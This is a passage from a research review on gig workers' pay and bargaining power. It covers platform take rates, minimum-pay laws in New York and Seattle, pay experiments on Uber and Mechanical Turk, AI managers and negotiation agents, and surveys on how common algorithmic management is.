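The audit's evidence on predictability is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, to predict pay in later years. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge may have lost its value.

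Their full results don't fit that conclusion well. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. A score as extreme as −54 could easily come from a change in how Uber recorded some trip detail. Models trained and tested on trips from the same year did about as well after dynamic pricing as before, so pay still followed a pattern, though perhaps one that drivers would need time to learn.

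### FairFare: what drivers think Uber takes

Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a web tool with a drivers' union in Colorado (*FairFare*, 2025). Drivers connected their Uber accounts through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data, and the tool collected their trip histories. The union recruited 45 drivers, who supplied records of 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. On average, passengers paid $24.71 per ride and Uber charged $7.44 in fees, a take rate of 30 per cent.

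This take rate is not comparable with the 25 per cent in the UK, because FairFare drops every ride on which Uber lost money and the Oxford audit keeps them. If nine rides each have a take rate of 30 per cent and a tenth ride has a take rate of −20 per cent, the mean is 25 per cent with the tenth ride and 30 per cent without it. FairFare's formula also subtracts tips from the price before calculating the percentage, so if the $24.71 price includes the average tip of $2.82, the take rate is really 34 per cent.

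Before seeing their own results, drivers guessed that Uber took 55 per cent of their fares. The actual figure for these drivers was 33 per cent, and they considered 21 per cent fair. Drivers who overestimate the platform's cut this much may quit or join a union for reasons that accurate figures would weaken. But the actual cut was still 12 percentage points above what they thought fair, so accurate figures would not have removed the grievance.

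Surge rides, which Uber prices higher because demand is high, cost passengers about $6 more than the average ride. Uber's fees were about $3 higher, while drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher. But surge rides were slightly shorter than average. FairFare also leaves out bonuses, so these figures understate drivers' extra pay if Uber records some of it as a bonus.

A platform can also have a good reason to separate a driver's pay from the fare. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) explains why Uber, where Nazerzadeh worked, switched drivers' surge pay from a percentage increase to a fixed sum added to each trip. With a percentage, a driver could earn more by rejecting short trips during a surge and waiting for a long one. A fixed sum makes short trips more attractive even if Uber pays drivers the same total. Uber's share of the fare then rises on long, expensive trips and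 falls on short ones. A higher share on expensive trips is therefore not enough to show that drivers have lost money overall.

In Colorado, Uber's take rate peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021–22 and had fallen to about 24 per cent in 2024. Calacci and colleagues believe that Uber introduced algorithmic pay in many American cities in early 2022, close to the peak, so the Colorado trend also does not fit a simple account in which algorithms raised Uber's share. They could not establish when the change reached Colorado, and with only 45 drivers in the data, the trend may partly reflect who was driving in which year.

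Union organisers said the data had helped them in negotiations over a Colorado law, passed in 2024, that requires platforms to show drivers what passengers paid. They said examples of single rides with take rates above 80 per cent were more useful than averages. Access to pay data may therefore have strengthened drivers politically before it changed anyone's pay, although the researchers could not trace any wording in the law to their data.

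### Lyft's 70 per cent guarantee

In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers at least 70 per cent of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other external fees. It also began showing them how it divided each fare. Los Angeles got both changes three months before neighbouring areas. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used this delay to compare drivers in Lyft data on 47 million rides.

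Li and colleagues estimate that the changes increased weekly hours by 8.6 to 33.3 per cent, depending on the comparison. Lyft also earned 10.5 to 63.2 per cent more per hour of driving. The researchers conclude that drivers, passengers and the company all gained, and suggest that guarantees of this kind could replace minimum-pay laws.

The lower end of the range for hours is more believable. Drivers entered the treated group when they completed a trip in Los Angeles, so all of them were working that week, while some drivers in the comparison group were not. This difference can exaggerate the policy's effect. The 8.6 per cent estimate reduces the problem by comparing the hours of 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers with their own hours a year earlier.

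The reported rise in drivers' hourly earnings, 18 to 81 per cent, is harder to believe. In the summary data, a week without driving counts as zero earnings per hour. If the estimates use the same figures, someone who drives in more weeks at the same pay will appear to have received a raise. Lyft's data also don't record when drivers became available, so the researchers counted hours only from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger. This measure leaves out waiting time, which was the source of most of the loss in the UK.

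Drivers who had already received over 70 per cent in every week before the change increased their hours by 31 per cent, while the rest increased theirs by 42 per cent. Li and colleagues take the first group's increase as evidence that disclosure mattered as well as the guarantee. However, the bias from comparing working drivers with inactive ones would also produce an increase in both groups.

The study also does not establish where the extra hours came from. Preliminary results suggest that people who also drove for other apps responded more. If drivers moved to Lyft from Uber, they had a usable outside option, and Lyft gained by offering better terms than its rival. If both companies offered the same guarantee, much of the increase in hours might disappear.

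Drivers who share their pay records can show what they earned on every app they use, but they are volunteers and cannot see how many other drivers were waiting nearby. Lyft could supply data on all its drivers in an area and on every customer who opened the app, but not on work for its rivals. It also had a say in what became public, and Li and colleagues withheld some results on demand to protect confidential information. A company can also refuse to share its data if it expects an unflattering result.

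### Who paid for minimum-pay rules

Laws that force platforms to pay more per trip let researchers test whether drivers keep the raise and who pays for it. New York City introduced the first American pay minimum for ride-hailing drivers in February 2019. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) used data on 500 million trips and found that drivers' pay rose by about 9 per cent in the first year. Fares rose only slightly, and not much more than in Chicago, which had no such rule. According to the summary in the Center for New York City Affairs' *Posts tagged Low-paid wage and gig workers*, passengers also waited less, and the companies absorbed part of the cost by keeping a smaller share of fares.

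The companies' smaller share may not have lasted. A researcher at the UCLA Labor Center told The City (2023) that fares had since risen and that the companies were taking a larger share than they had two years earlier, which Uber and Lyft disputed. Minimum pay for drivers does not stop a platform from raising fares and keeping the difference. The researcher's team recommended a cap on the companies' share.

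New York's formula also covered waiting indirectly, by requiring higher pay per trip when drivers spent less of their time with passengers. To give drivers $28 an hour when they have a passenger half the time, a platform has to pay $56 for each hour with a passenger. If they have one 70 per cent of the time, $40 is enough. According to WageIndicator's *What NYC’s 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means*, platforms responded by locking drivers out of the app at quiet times, which made the remaining drivers look busier. A locked-out driver earns nothing but does not count as waiting, so in this case less recorded waiting could mean drivers were worse off.

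In January 2024, Seattle set minimum pay for app-based delivery work at $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 per job if that was higher. Average base pay per delivery rose from $5.37 to $12.52, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*. In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) examined whether drivers were better off. They used data from Gridwise, an app that tracks drivers' earnings across platforms and covers about a tenth of drivers in Washington State. They compared drivers who had mostly worked in Seattle with those who had worked elsewhere in the state.

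The table covers drivers who had been making more than about 20 deliveries a month. Their changes in pay are smaller than those for the city as a whole because these drivers also made many deliveries just outside the city.

| Outcome for active Seattle drivers | Change |
|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | −$1.51 |
| Other payments per delivery | +$0.91 |
| Total pay per delivery, $10.37 before the law | +$3.56 |
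| Deliveries per month | −26% |
| Waiting time between deliveries | about +5 minutes |
| Monthly earnings after the first month | no detectable change |

Total pay per delivery rose by 34 per cent, but the number of deliveries fell by 26 per cent, so monthly earnings barely changed (1.34 × 0.74 ≈ 0.99). Drivers did not clearly work fewer hours, though that estimate is imprecise. They also drove further between jobs. Tips fell partly because Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting Seattle customers tip when they ordered. Several platforms also added a fee of about $5 per order, and the total number of deliveries in the Gridwise data declined.

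An and colleagues explain the result with a model in which anyone can become a driver. When a delivery pays more, more people log in and each of them gets fewer jobs, until driving is again worth no more than the next best alternative. Within three months, newcomers were doing most of the Seattle deliveries in the data. In this model, a pay floor raises earnings only if something limits entry and total orders fall by a smaller percentage than pay rises.

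New York probably met both conditions. The city had stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licences six months before its pay rule, and An and colleagues cite an estimate from the New York study that a 1 per cent rise in fares reduced trips by only 0.68 per cent. Without a limit on entry, drivers could not keep their gains from a pay law. The same process could have eroded the gains of Lyft's drivers, whom Li and colleagues followed for only three months. An and colleagues also cite research finding that when Uber itself raised pay per trip, longer waits cancelled out the gain.

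The city interprets the evidence on Seattle's law differently. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses data that the law requires companies to submit, covering 92,801 workers over the first 18 months. Company pay averaged $30.12 per engaged hour after mileage costs, but only $15.98 per hour online after all expenses, or $19.98 with tips and bonuses. Pay per hour online and the number of orders both rose between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

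The city's report does not refute An and colleagues, because the city has no company data from before the law. The city reports that orders fell in the first weeks after the law took effect and later grew, but without earlier figures it cannot tell whether they returned to their previous level. It cites an outside estimate that pay before the law had been as low as $3.17 per hour online, but comparing later pay with that figure leaves out tips, which had made up nearly half of earnings and then shrank. On the other hand, Gridwise users are unusually active drivers, and An and colleagues could not rule out small gains for the many people who deliver only occasionally.

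DoorDash's *Two Years Later* reports that hourly earnings on its app were nearly 25 per cent lower in the first three quarters of 2025 than in 2023, and that the average wait between offers was about 20 minutes. DoorDash opposes the law and chose which numbers to publish, but the independent study also found longer waits. GeekWire reports that the companies and the city still disagree about whether the law helped workers. Company records from 2023 covering all drivers, with tips and waiting time, would do much to settle the dispute.

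Platforms do not seem to have funded the raise out of their fees, which grew from 18.5 per cent of what customers paid in the first half of 2024 to 19.6 per cent in the first half of 2025. This percentage isn't comparable with a ride-hailing take rate, because the customer's payment includes the food and the fees exclude commissions from restaurants. The burden fell on customers, who paid more per order, and on active drivers, who received lower tips and waited longer.

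### Does each driver get a different price?

Platforms that set pay separately for each trip could also set it separately for each worker. The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for companies collecting data on people at work and using it to set their pay. Dubal argues that this practice undermines the chance of a stable income, and likens the result to gambling in a casino. As with the individual job offers discussed earlier, people with poor alternatives would have the most to lose.

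Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, which would help both them and Uber, or offering lower pay to drivers who rarely refuse trips.

Some of the Oxford results are relevant, but none is a direct test. The 93 drivers who lost and the 21 who gained had earned similar amounts before dynamic pricing, and their pay then diverged. Individual prices could cause that, but so could differences in neighbourhood or working hours. Drivers whose pay held up had slightly higher acceptance rates, the opposite of what one would expect if Uber offered less to drivers who accept almost anything. But the difference was small, and people who get good offers accept more of them.

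The prediction models cannot settle the question either. Trip details explained nearly 90 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024, so large differences in what workers earn for the same trip are unlikely. But paying some workers 5 per cent less would hardly change that figure, because most of the variation comes from differences in trip length.

Surveying workers about their pay is even less conclusive. In *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) asked 236 online workers whether they agreed with five statements that the researchers consider myths, including that people who do the same task for the same hours get equal pay. All but nine agreed with at least one. The survey measured beliefs about pay, which can be inaccurate. FairFare's drivers were wrong about their own fares by more than 20 percentage points.

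A direct test would compare what a platform offers different drivers for the same trip at the same moment. Experiments that vary pay offers can create such comparisons. Platforms' logs may already contain some, because a trip that one driver refuses usually goes to another. The second offer may be higher because the passenger has been waiting longer, so a researcher would have to compare many refused trips and check whether the pay offered depended on which driver was next. Drivers' own files are a poor substitute because two volunteers will rarely have been offered the same trip. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to information about automated systems that affect their pay, but a general description of a pricing system would not show whether two people were offered different pay for the same job.

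## Experiments on pay offers, AI managers and negotiation

Researchers who compare occupations, firms or drivers have to ask why one group got the lower pay or the new software. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning them at random. If a researcher draws lots to choose which drivers get a raise, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a clear difference in their later behavior must come from the raise.

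Most experiments change conditions for a few people in a market that otherwise stays the same. An experiment that raised pay for a few hundred Seattle couriers, for example, would have overstated the gain in earnings because it would have missed the influx of new couriers that followed the city's pay law.

### Random pay on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where anyone can post small online tasks at a fixed price. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) reanalysed five experiments that had randomised pay on the site. They found that pay hardly affects how many workers a poster loses, even though workers can move to another poster's task with a few clicks.

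Three of these experiments had two stages. Workers first did a simple task and said whether they wanted to hear about future work. The experimenters then randomly divided those who said yes into groups and offered every group the same new task at a different rate of pay, showing each group only its own offer. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether a product review was positive. Of the 600 workers offered 3 cents, 357 took the task. At 5 cents, 371 out of 600 did, so raising the pay by two thirds attracted only 4 per cent more workers.

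Pooling the three experiments, Dube and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.06, so a poster who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose about 0.6 per cent of its recruits. In the other two experiments, people who had just finished a task received an offer of a random bonus to continue, and the elasticities were about 0.05 and 0.23. The weighted average of all five is 0.14, compared with a median of about 2 in wider research on employers. Dube and colleagues calculate that, if posters choose the most profitable price, workers on the site receive less than 20 per cent of what they produce.

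That figure may not apply to ordinary jobs. Everyone in the two-stage experiments had already asked for more work from the same poster, and some people accept these tasks for reasons other than money. In one experiment, 68 of 131 workers took a task thinking up uses for a brick for no pay, and 82 of 118 took it for 25 cents. The tiny sums don't fully explain the weak response to pay, because raising the pay for another task from 50 cents to $1.50 also made little difference.

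Dube and colleagues also estimated the elasticity without an experiment, from how quickly tasks disappeared from the site. In the raw data, better-paid tasks stayed up longer, presumably because they were less attractive in other ways. When the researchers used machine learning to control for each task's description and other features, they estimated an elasticity of 0.08, close to the experimental 0.06. Estimates for separate periods ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. Randomised pay can therefore serve as a check on cheaper methods that researchers could apply every month.

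Posters probably have power partly because workers cannot sort tasks by actual hourly pay. Dube and colleagues suggest that their predictions could help rank tasks by attractiveness. If an AI assistant ranked tasks this way for workers, repeating the pay experiments would show whether posters had lost power.

### Driving more or leaving Lyft

An Uber driver can respond to a raise by working more hours in total or by moving hours from a rival app. Both responses limit Uber's power to cut pay, but only the second depends on having another employer. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) separated them in *Outside Options and Labor Supply* by combining random pay offers with differences in drivers' access to Lyft.

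Caldwell and Oehlsen describe the design in an earlier version of the study, *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap* (2018). They offered random samples of drivers in Boston and Houston a week without Uber's commission, which raised hourly earnings by 25 to 39 per cent. About 60 per cent of the drivers accepted. Lyft did not operate in Houston during the first experiment there. In Boston, Lyft required cars from 2004 or later, while Uber allowed cars from 2001, so owners of the oldest cars could drive only for Uber.

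In Houston, when Lyft was not operating there, a 10 per cent raise led women to drive about 7 per cent more hours for Uber and men about 3 per cent more. Women's larger response could not have come from a greater readiness to switch platforms, because there was no rival platform to switch from, though Uber's records alone might suggest that explanation. Where Lyft was available, it increased the response of women and men by about the same amount.

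Across the experiments, the 2018 version put the elasticity of Uber hours at 0.8 for drivers without access to Lyft and 1.28 for drivers with it. The 2026 version finds that access to one competitor nearly doubles the elasticity and cuts the implied markdown from 68 to about 50 per cent. These markdowns appear to be shares of the revenue from an extra hour, not of the wage. If so, Uber would profit most by paying drivers 32 cents of each extra dollar of revenue where it has no competitor and about 50 cents where it has one.

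The raise was assigned at random, but access to Lyft depended on the age of a driver's car, and people with old cars may differ from other drivers in ways that affect their hours. The raise also lasted only a week, so drivers could postpone other plans to take advantage of it, which they could not keep doing after a permanent raise.

The elasticity of switching is harder to estimate, because Uber does not observe hours driven for Lyft. Caldwell and Oehlsen infer it from a separate Uber bonus scheme, in which a 10 per cent raise led men without access to Lyft to drive 10 per cent more and men with access to drive almost 14 per cent more. A man with access who drives 93 hours for Uber and 7 for Lyft would therefore add about 13 Uber hours. If his total hours rise by only 10, as they would without Lyft, the other 3 must come from Lyft. A 10 per cent raise thus reduces his Lyft hours by roughly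 40 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 4.

Caldwell and Oehlsen's estimates of the switching elasticity range from 2 to 4, but these depend heavily on the 93 per cent share, which comes from other research. Their own data suggested, very imprecisely, that men did only about half of their driving on Uber. With an even split, the same calculation would imply that drivers work more hours for Lyft when Uber pays more, which makes no sense. The finding that a rival app weakens Uber's power over drivers is much better supported than any estimate of how readily they switch.

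### AI managers that pay less

Pay experiments measure how much power an employer has, whatever software it uses. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) varied the manager instead of the pay offer. It recruited 382 Minecraft players and gave them three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker was paid 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

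Dong and colleagues randomly assigned workers to a human manager, a human manager who received an AI's recommendation, or one of two AI systems. One AI applied human-written rules about how fast a worker should progress. The other was a decision-tree model trained on crowdworkers' ratings of recorded games.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Rounds rated "advanced" | Perceived fairness, compared with human manager | Motivation, compared with human manager |
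|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 46% | – | – |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | 31% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | 1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Decision-tree AI | 11 cents | 1% | Lower | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40 per cent less than human managers did, with no detectable loss of motivation. Workers who got a lower rating than they had given themselves tended to call it unfair under human managers, but this link was weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm's decision as less intentional and so take less offence. The decision-tree AI cut pay by about 60 per cent, and its workers found it less fair and lost motivation.

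The rule-based AI may still have reduced motivation, even though the experiment found no clear change, because the margin of error includes a drop as large as the one under the decision-tree AI. The money at stake was also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, so over three rounds the rule-based AI reduced a worker's total earnings by 4 per cent, from about $8.67 to $8.34. People might react differently to losing 40 per cent of a salary.

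The 40 per cent figure reflects how strictly this particular system rated people, so it is not an estimate of how AI managers generally affect pay. An employer could make such a system more generous or harsher. Most workers had rated themselves intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating in 88 per cent of rounds, so many may not have known that a human would have paid them more.

The experiment concerns fairness norms rather than bargaining weight, since workers could not negotiate with their manager or talk to each other. But resentment can still affect bargaining, because resentful workers may work less hard or organise. If workers resent a low rating less when it comes from software, an employer can pay them less even though their outside options are the same.

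### Paying AI users less

In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) found that people consistently paid less to workers who used AI than to those who did not, across 13 studies with 4,956 participants. This happened both in hypothetical scenarios and when participants paid gig workers real money. The penalty also appeared at different levels of perceived work quality.

Kim and colleagues attribute the penalty to participants' beliefs that AI users had worked less hard and contributed less of the central idea. Workers who did the creative part of the job themselves avoided most of the penalty. Contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced it, an example of the institutional power that sociologists describe.

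Lower pay for less effort does not necessarily mean a smaller bargaining weight. Suppose a logo is worth $100 to a client, and the designer values the time it takes at $60. An even split of the $40 surplus gives a price of $80. If AI reduces the value of her time on the job to $20, an even split gives a price of $60. The client pays $20 less, but the designer's gain doubles from $20 to $40. If the client wrongly believes that AI saved her time and the job still takes $60 worth of it, a price of $60 leaves her with no gain.

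Beliefs about ability matter too. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked profiles showing other workers' accuracy and AI use in a first job, and earned more if they correctly predicted who would do well in a second. They still marked down people who had relied on AI, which suggests that they actually expected those people to do worse. Fairness norms also play a part. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that people were willing to give up their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who had used a language model. Because they gained nothing by doing this, neither bargaining nor a forecast of performance explains their choice.

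### Encouraging job candidates to ask for more

Participants in these studies decided what someone else would earn. In *Pushing the Envelope*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) instead studied people negotiating their own pay. Their two field experiments involved over 3,100 job seekers in the American technology industry and ran from May 2023 to February 2025, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Neither experiment tested AI, but they provide a baseline for judging what AI advice might add.

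Some candidates received a message encouraging them to negotiate, with figures on how many people negotiate and how often they succeed. The share who tried rose from 53.7 to 61.0 per cent, and the share who got a better offer rose from 30.3 to 36.8 per cent, so nearly nine in ten of the additional attempts seem to have succeeded. The effect was concentrated among people who had underestimated how common or successful negotiation is.

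Cullen and colleagues also gave some candidates a discount of over 80 per cent on personal coaching, which normally cost at least $1,250. Only 2.9 per cent bought it, compared with 1.1 per cent at full price, and attempts to negotiate did not clearly increase. In a second group, recruited next to the coaching service's booking button, the discount raised the share who bought coaching by 24 percentage points but had no clear effect on attempts to negotiate. Most of the 117 academic experts they surveyed had expected coaching to work better than encouragement.

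Encouragement led people to use bargaining power they already had, because many had feared that the employer would withdraw the offer. It did not improve anyone's outside option. A literature review cited by UCLA Anderson Review found that managers withdraw offers far less often than candidates believe. An AI assistant might therefore help more by telling candidates that employers expect them to negotiate than by drafting the email. The number of attempts does not show whether coaching gets better terms for people who would have negotiated anyway.

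If everyone had such an assistant, employers would change their offers. Cullen and colleagues treated too few people to observe this, so they modelled it. In the most favourable outcome, employers expect every candidate to push back, so they make high offers from the start and nobody needs to negotiate. Workers would then have more bargaining power, even though a survey would find far fewer negotiations. Employers might instead open with lower offers to leave room for the expected request, and the experiment cannot show which reaction would prevail.

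### When one side has the better AI

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is close to a direct test of unequal AI representation. In December 2025, Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to use either Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

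For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. By contrast, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites research in which results still varied substantially depending on whom the agent represented.

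The higher prices may reflect better haggling, meaning a larger bargaining weight, or better outside options. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid against each other, while Haiku sold the same ruby for $35. Opus, the stronger agent, seems to have gained from rival offers as well as from haggling.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The participants were colleagues trading ping-pong balls and used bicycles, so the prices and goodwill may not carry over to wage talks. But the result suggests that complaints may be an unreliable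 way to detect unequal AI representation.

A better agent can also help the other side. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours, so a trade could benefit both parties. Depending on the game, players could ask an AI for recommendations, get its feedback on their proposals, or let it act for them. When players let the AI act for them, counterparts who were not using it gained 21.6 per cent more surplus, because it proposed better trades. The evidence that users themselves gained was weaker.

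Zhu and colleagues gave every member of a group access to the same kind of AI help and let them decide at each turn whether to use it, so the experiment did not randomly give AI to one side and not the other. It does show that people may forgo the benefits of a capable agent. Of the participants, 44 per cent preferred receiving recommendations and 19 per cent preferred handing over control, but only handing over control clearly raised a group's total surplus. With the other kinds of help, people often changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

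Negotiation training may partly make up for having no AI. In a simulated hiring negotiation in *PieArena* (2026), students who had just finished a semester-long negotiation course bargained against OpenAI's GPT-5. The students won 53.8 per cent of the surplus and the model 46.2 per cent, but with a sample of only 40, the difference was not statistically significant. Few job candidates have taken such a course.

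Better information does not reliably help an AI agent either. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where AI agents represented both buyer and seller, the better-informed side got less of the surplus with all five models tested. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave the seller's agent information about the buyer's preferences. This helped the buyer but not the seller, because the seller's agent made concessions without getting enough in return. An employer that knows a lot about its applicants may therefore gain little from that knowledge if it has such an agent negotiate, although a better model could remove this weakness.

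AI can also leave both sides better off without representing either. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain. For some pairs, an AI then interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 per cent of the time. Both sides can gain from a larger surplus whether their bargaining weights stay the same or shift in either direction, so the acceptance rate does not measure bargaining power.

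### An experiment on the threat of automation

Researchers cannot use robot counts or exposure scores to separate the effects of the threat of automation from the effects of its use. An experiment could do so by changing what workers believe about being replaced and then recording what pay they ask for. It could be modelled on Cullen and colleagues' encouragement trial.

Researchers could recruit people who are about to negotiate pay and ask them how likely it is that AI could do their job within two years. They would then randomly choose half of the participants to read accurate evidence about what AI can do in their occupation, while the other half read a text of equal length on an unrelated subject. Before the negotiation, they would ask each person for the lowest pay they would accept. Afterwards, they would collect the pay requested and the final offer, preferably from documents. If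 the evidence lowered people's requests but their employers had learned nothing new, the effect would come from workers' beliefs.

If pay requests vary by about 20 per cent around what similar people ask for, such a trial would need around 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2 per cent drop. The total across groups would be about the number Cullen and colleagues recruited.

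Frightening people about AI just before they negotiate could cost them money. A safer experiment would recruit only workers who overestimate the risk from AI and give half of them accurate, reassuring evidence. If that half requested and received more pay than the other half, exaggerated fear of AI had been lowering both their requests and their pay.

Employers' beliefs need a separate test, because a manager who thinks AI can replace an employee may offer less pay whatever the employee believes. To measure how a whole market reacts, researchers could inform a tenth of job seekers in some randomly chosen cities and most job seekers in others, then compare the offers made to uninformed job seekers in the two groups of cities. A difference would show that the effect had spread beyond the people they had informed.

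## Surveys and fieldwork on management by software

Two warehouse workers may earn the same hourly wage when only one of them can slow down if her back hurts, look up her own error record or get a supervisor to cancel an unfair warning. Payroll data don't show these differences, so researchers ask workers and managers about them or spend months or years among them. They can also ask what workers believe about their alternatives to the job, since these beliefs matter for pay even when they are wrong.

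### What workers think they could earn elsewhere

Economists usually assume that workers know roughly what other employers would pay them. Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer tested this in Germany in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024). They asked employees what they would expect to earn in another job and compared the answers with estimates of what they would actually earn. Most expected something close to their current pay. Workers whose pay would change by 10 per cent if they moved expected a change of only about 1 per cent.

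People at low-paying firms are too pessimistic about what they could earn elsewhere. When the researchers told some respondents what similar workers earned, those respondents corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for looking for jobs and negotiating pay. Plans are weaker evidence than resignations or raises, but these changes suggest that some people stay in badly paid jobs because they don't know how badly paid they are.

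A worker judges an offer against what she thinks she could get elsewhere. In the first wage example, pay fell from $30 to $28 an hour when the worker's outside option got worse. If she only believes it has got worse, and her employer knows this, an even split of the surplus as she sees it produces the same cut, even though every rival job is still available. Researchers can therefore measure beliefs as a separate part of bargaining power, using the gap between the outside option a worker expects and the one she has.

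The gap is hard to measure exactly because researchers have to infer a worker's true outside option from what similar people earn. Some apparent pessimism may be realistic, since a worker may know that she is slower than those people or cannot commute as far. But workers changed their expectations when given information, which is some evidence that their pessimism was mistaken, because those with good private reasons to expect less would have had little cause to change their minds.

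Surveying the same workers every year could show whether AI affects pay by changing what they believe they could earn elsewhere. If translators came to expect much lower pay elsewhere while the offers they received did not fall, their bargaining position would have weakened before any employer stopped hiring.

### How many people have software for a boss

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from about a tenth of workers to nine tenths of firms, with the highest coming from managers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey, published in 2025, of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. A firm counted as an adopter if its manager reported at least one of 15 uses of software, including scheduling, tracking location and setting targets. The adoption rate was 90 per cent in the United States, 79 per cent on average in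 France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 people of working age by telephone in all 27 EU countries (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*). Of those in work, 24 per cent said a device automatically allocated their hours, and 21 per cent said a device automatically allocated their tasks.

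The two surveys could both be right. Suppose ten firms have 100 workers each, and eight of them use scheduling software for a quarter of their staff. Eight of the ten managers will say their firm uses it, but only 200 of the 1,000 workers will have their hours set by it. The OECD also counts software that only records working time. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that this puts a company with a digital time clock in the same category as one that watches its staff closely and ranks them. They count digital monitoring separately, and 37 per cent of workers reported digital tracking of their hours.

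*Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) used an online survey of 1,273 US workers from the polling firm YouGov's panel. It found that 39.6 per cent had their schedules or tasks assigned automatically at least some of the time, and 68.5 per cent reported some form of electronic monitoring. The monitoring figure depends on a broad question about cameras, which covered any used "to monitor your work or workplace", so a cashier could truthfully say yes because of a camera meant for shoplifters.

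The American managers' answers are also oddly uniform. The OECD reports an average adoption rate of 90 per cent across tools that instruct, monitor and evaluate workers, the same as the rate for having any tool. Nearly every adopter must therefore have all three types, and more than three quarters of managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses. American firms may really use the tools this widely, but some managers may have ticked every box whether or not it applied.

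Surveys of workers also give differing results. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, finds that a computer program sets the hours of 10 per cent of employees, less than half the Joint Research Centre's figure.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | US managers | Firm uses at least one of 15 tools | 90% |
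| OECD | Managers in four European countries | Firm uses at least one of 15 tools | 79% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | US workers | Schedule or tasks assigned automatically, at least sometimes | 39.6% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Hours allocated automatically via a device | 24% |
| Eurofound | EU employees | Computer program determines hours | 10% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the last two rows. The Joint Research Centre asked whether shifts were "automatically allocated to you via a device". Its researchers meant decisions made with little or no human input, but they left that condition out of the question. An employee whose manager writes the rota by hand and sends it out through an app might say yes to this question and no to Eurofound's. Managers less often write task lists for an app to deliver, and the two surveys are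 much closer on tasks, at 21 and 18 per cent.

The choice of respondents also limits what surveys can show. In FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of over 6,000 Nordic union members, 76 per cent of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing reported some algorithmic management, but one would expect to find it there. UNI Europa (2025), a federation of service unions, collected 1,395 responses through its own members, and a third of the respondents worked in telecommunications. Surveys like these can reveal problems in particular jobs, but they cannot give a national rate.

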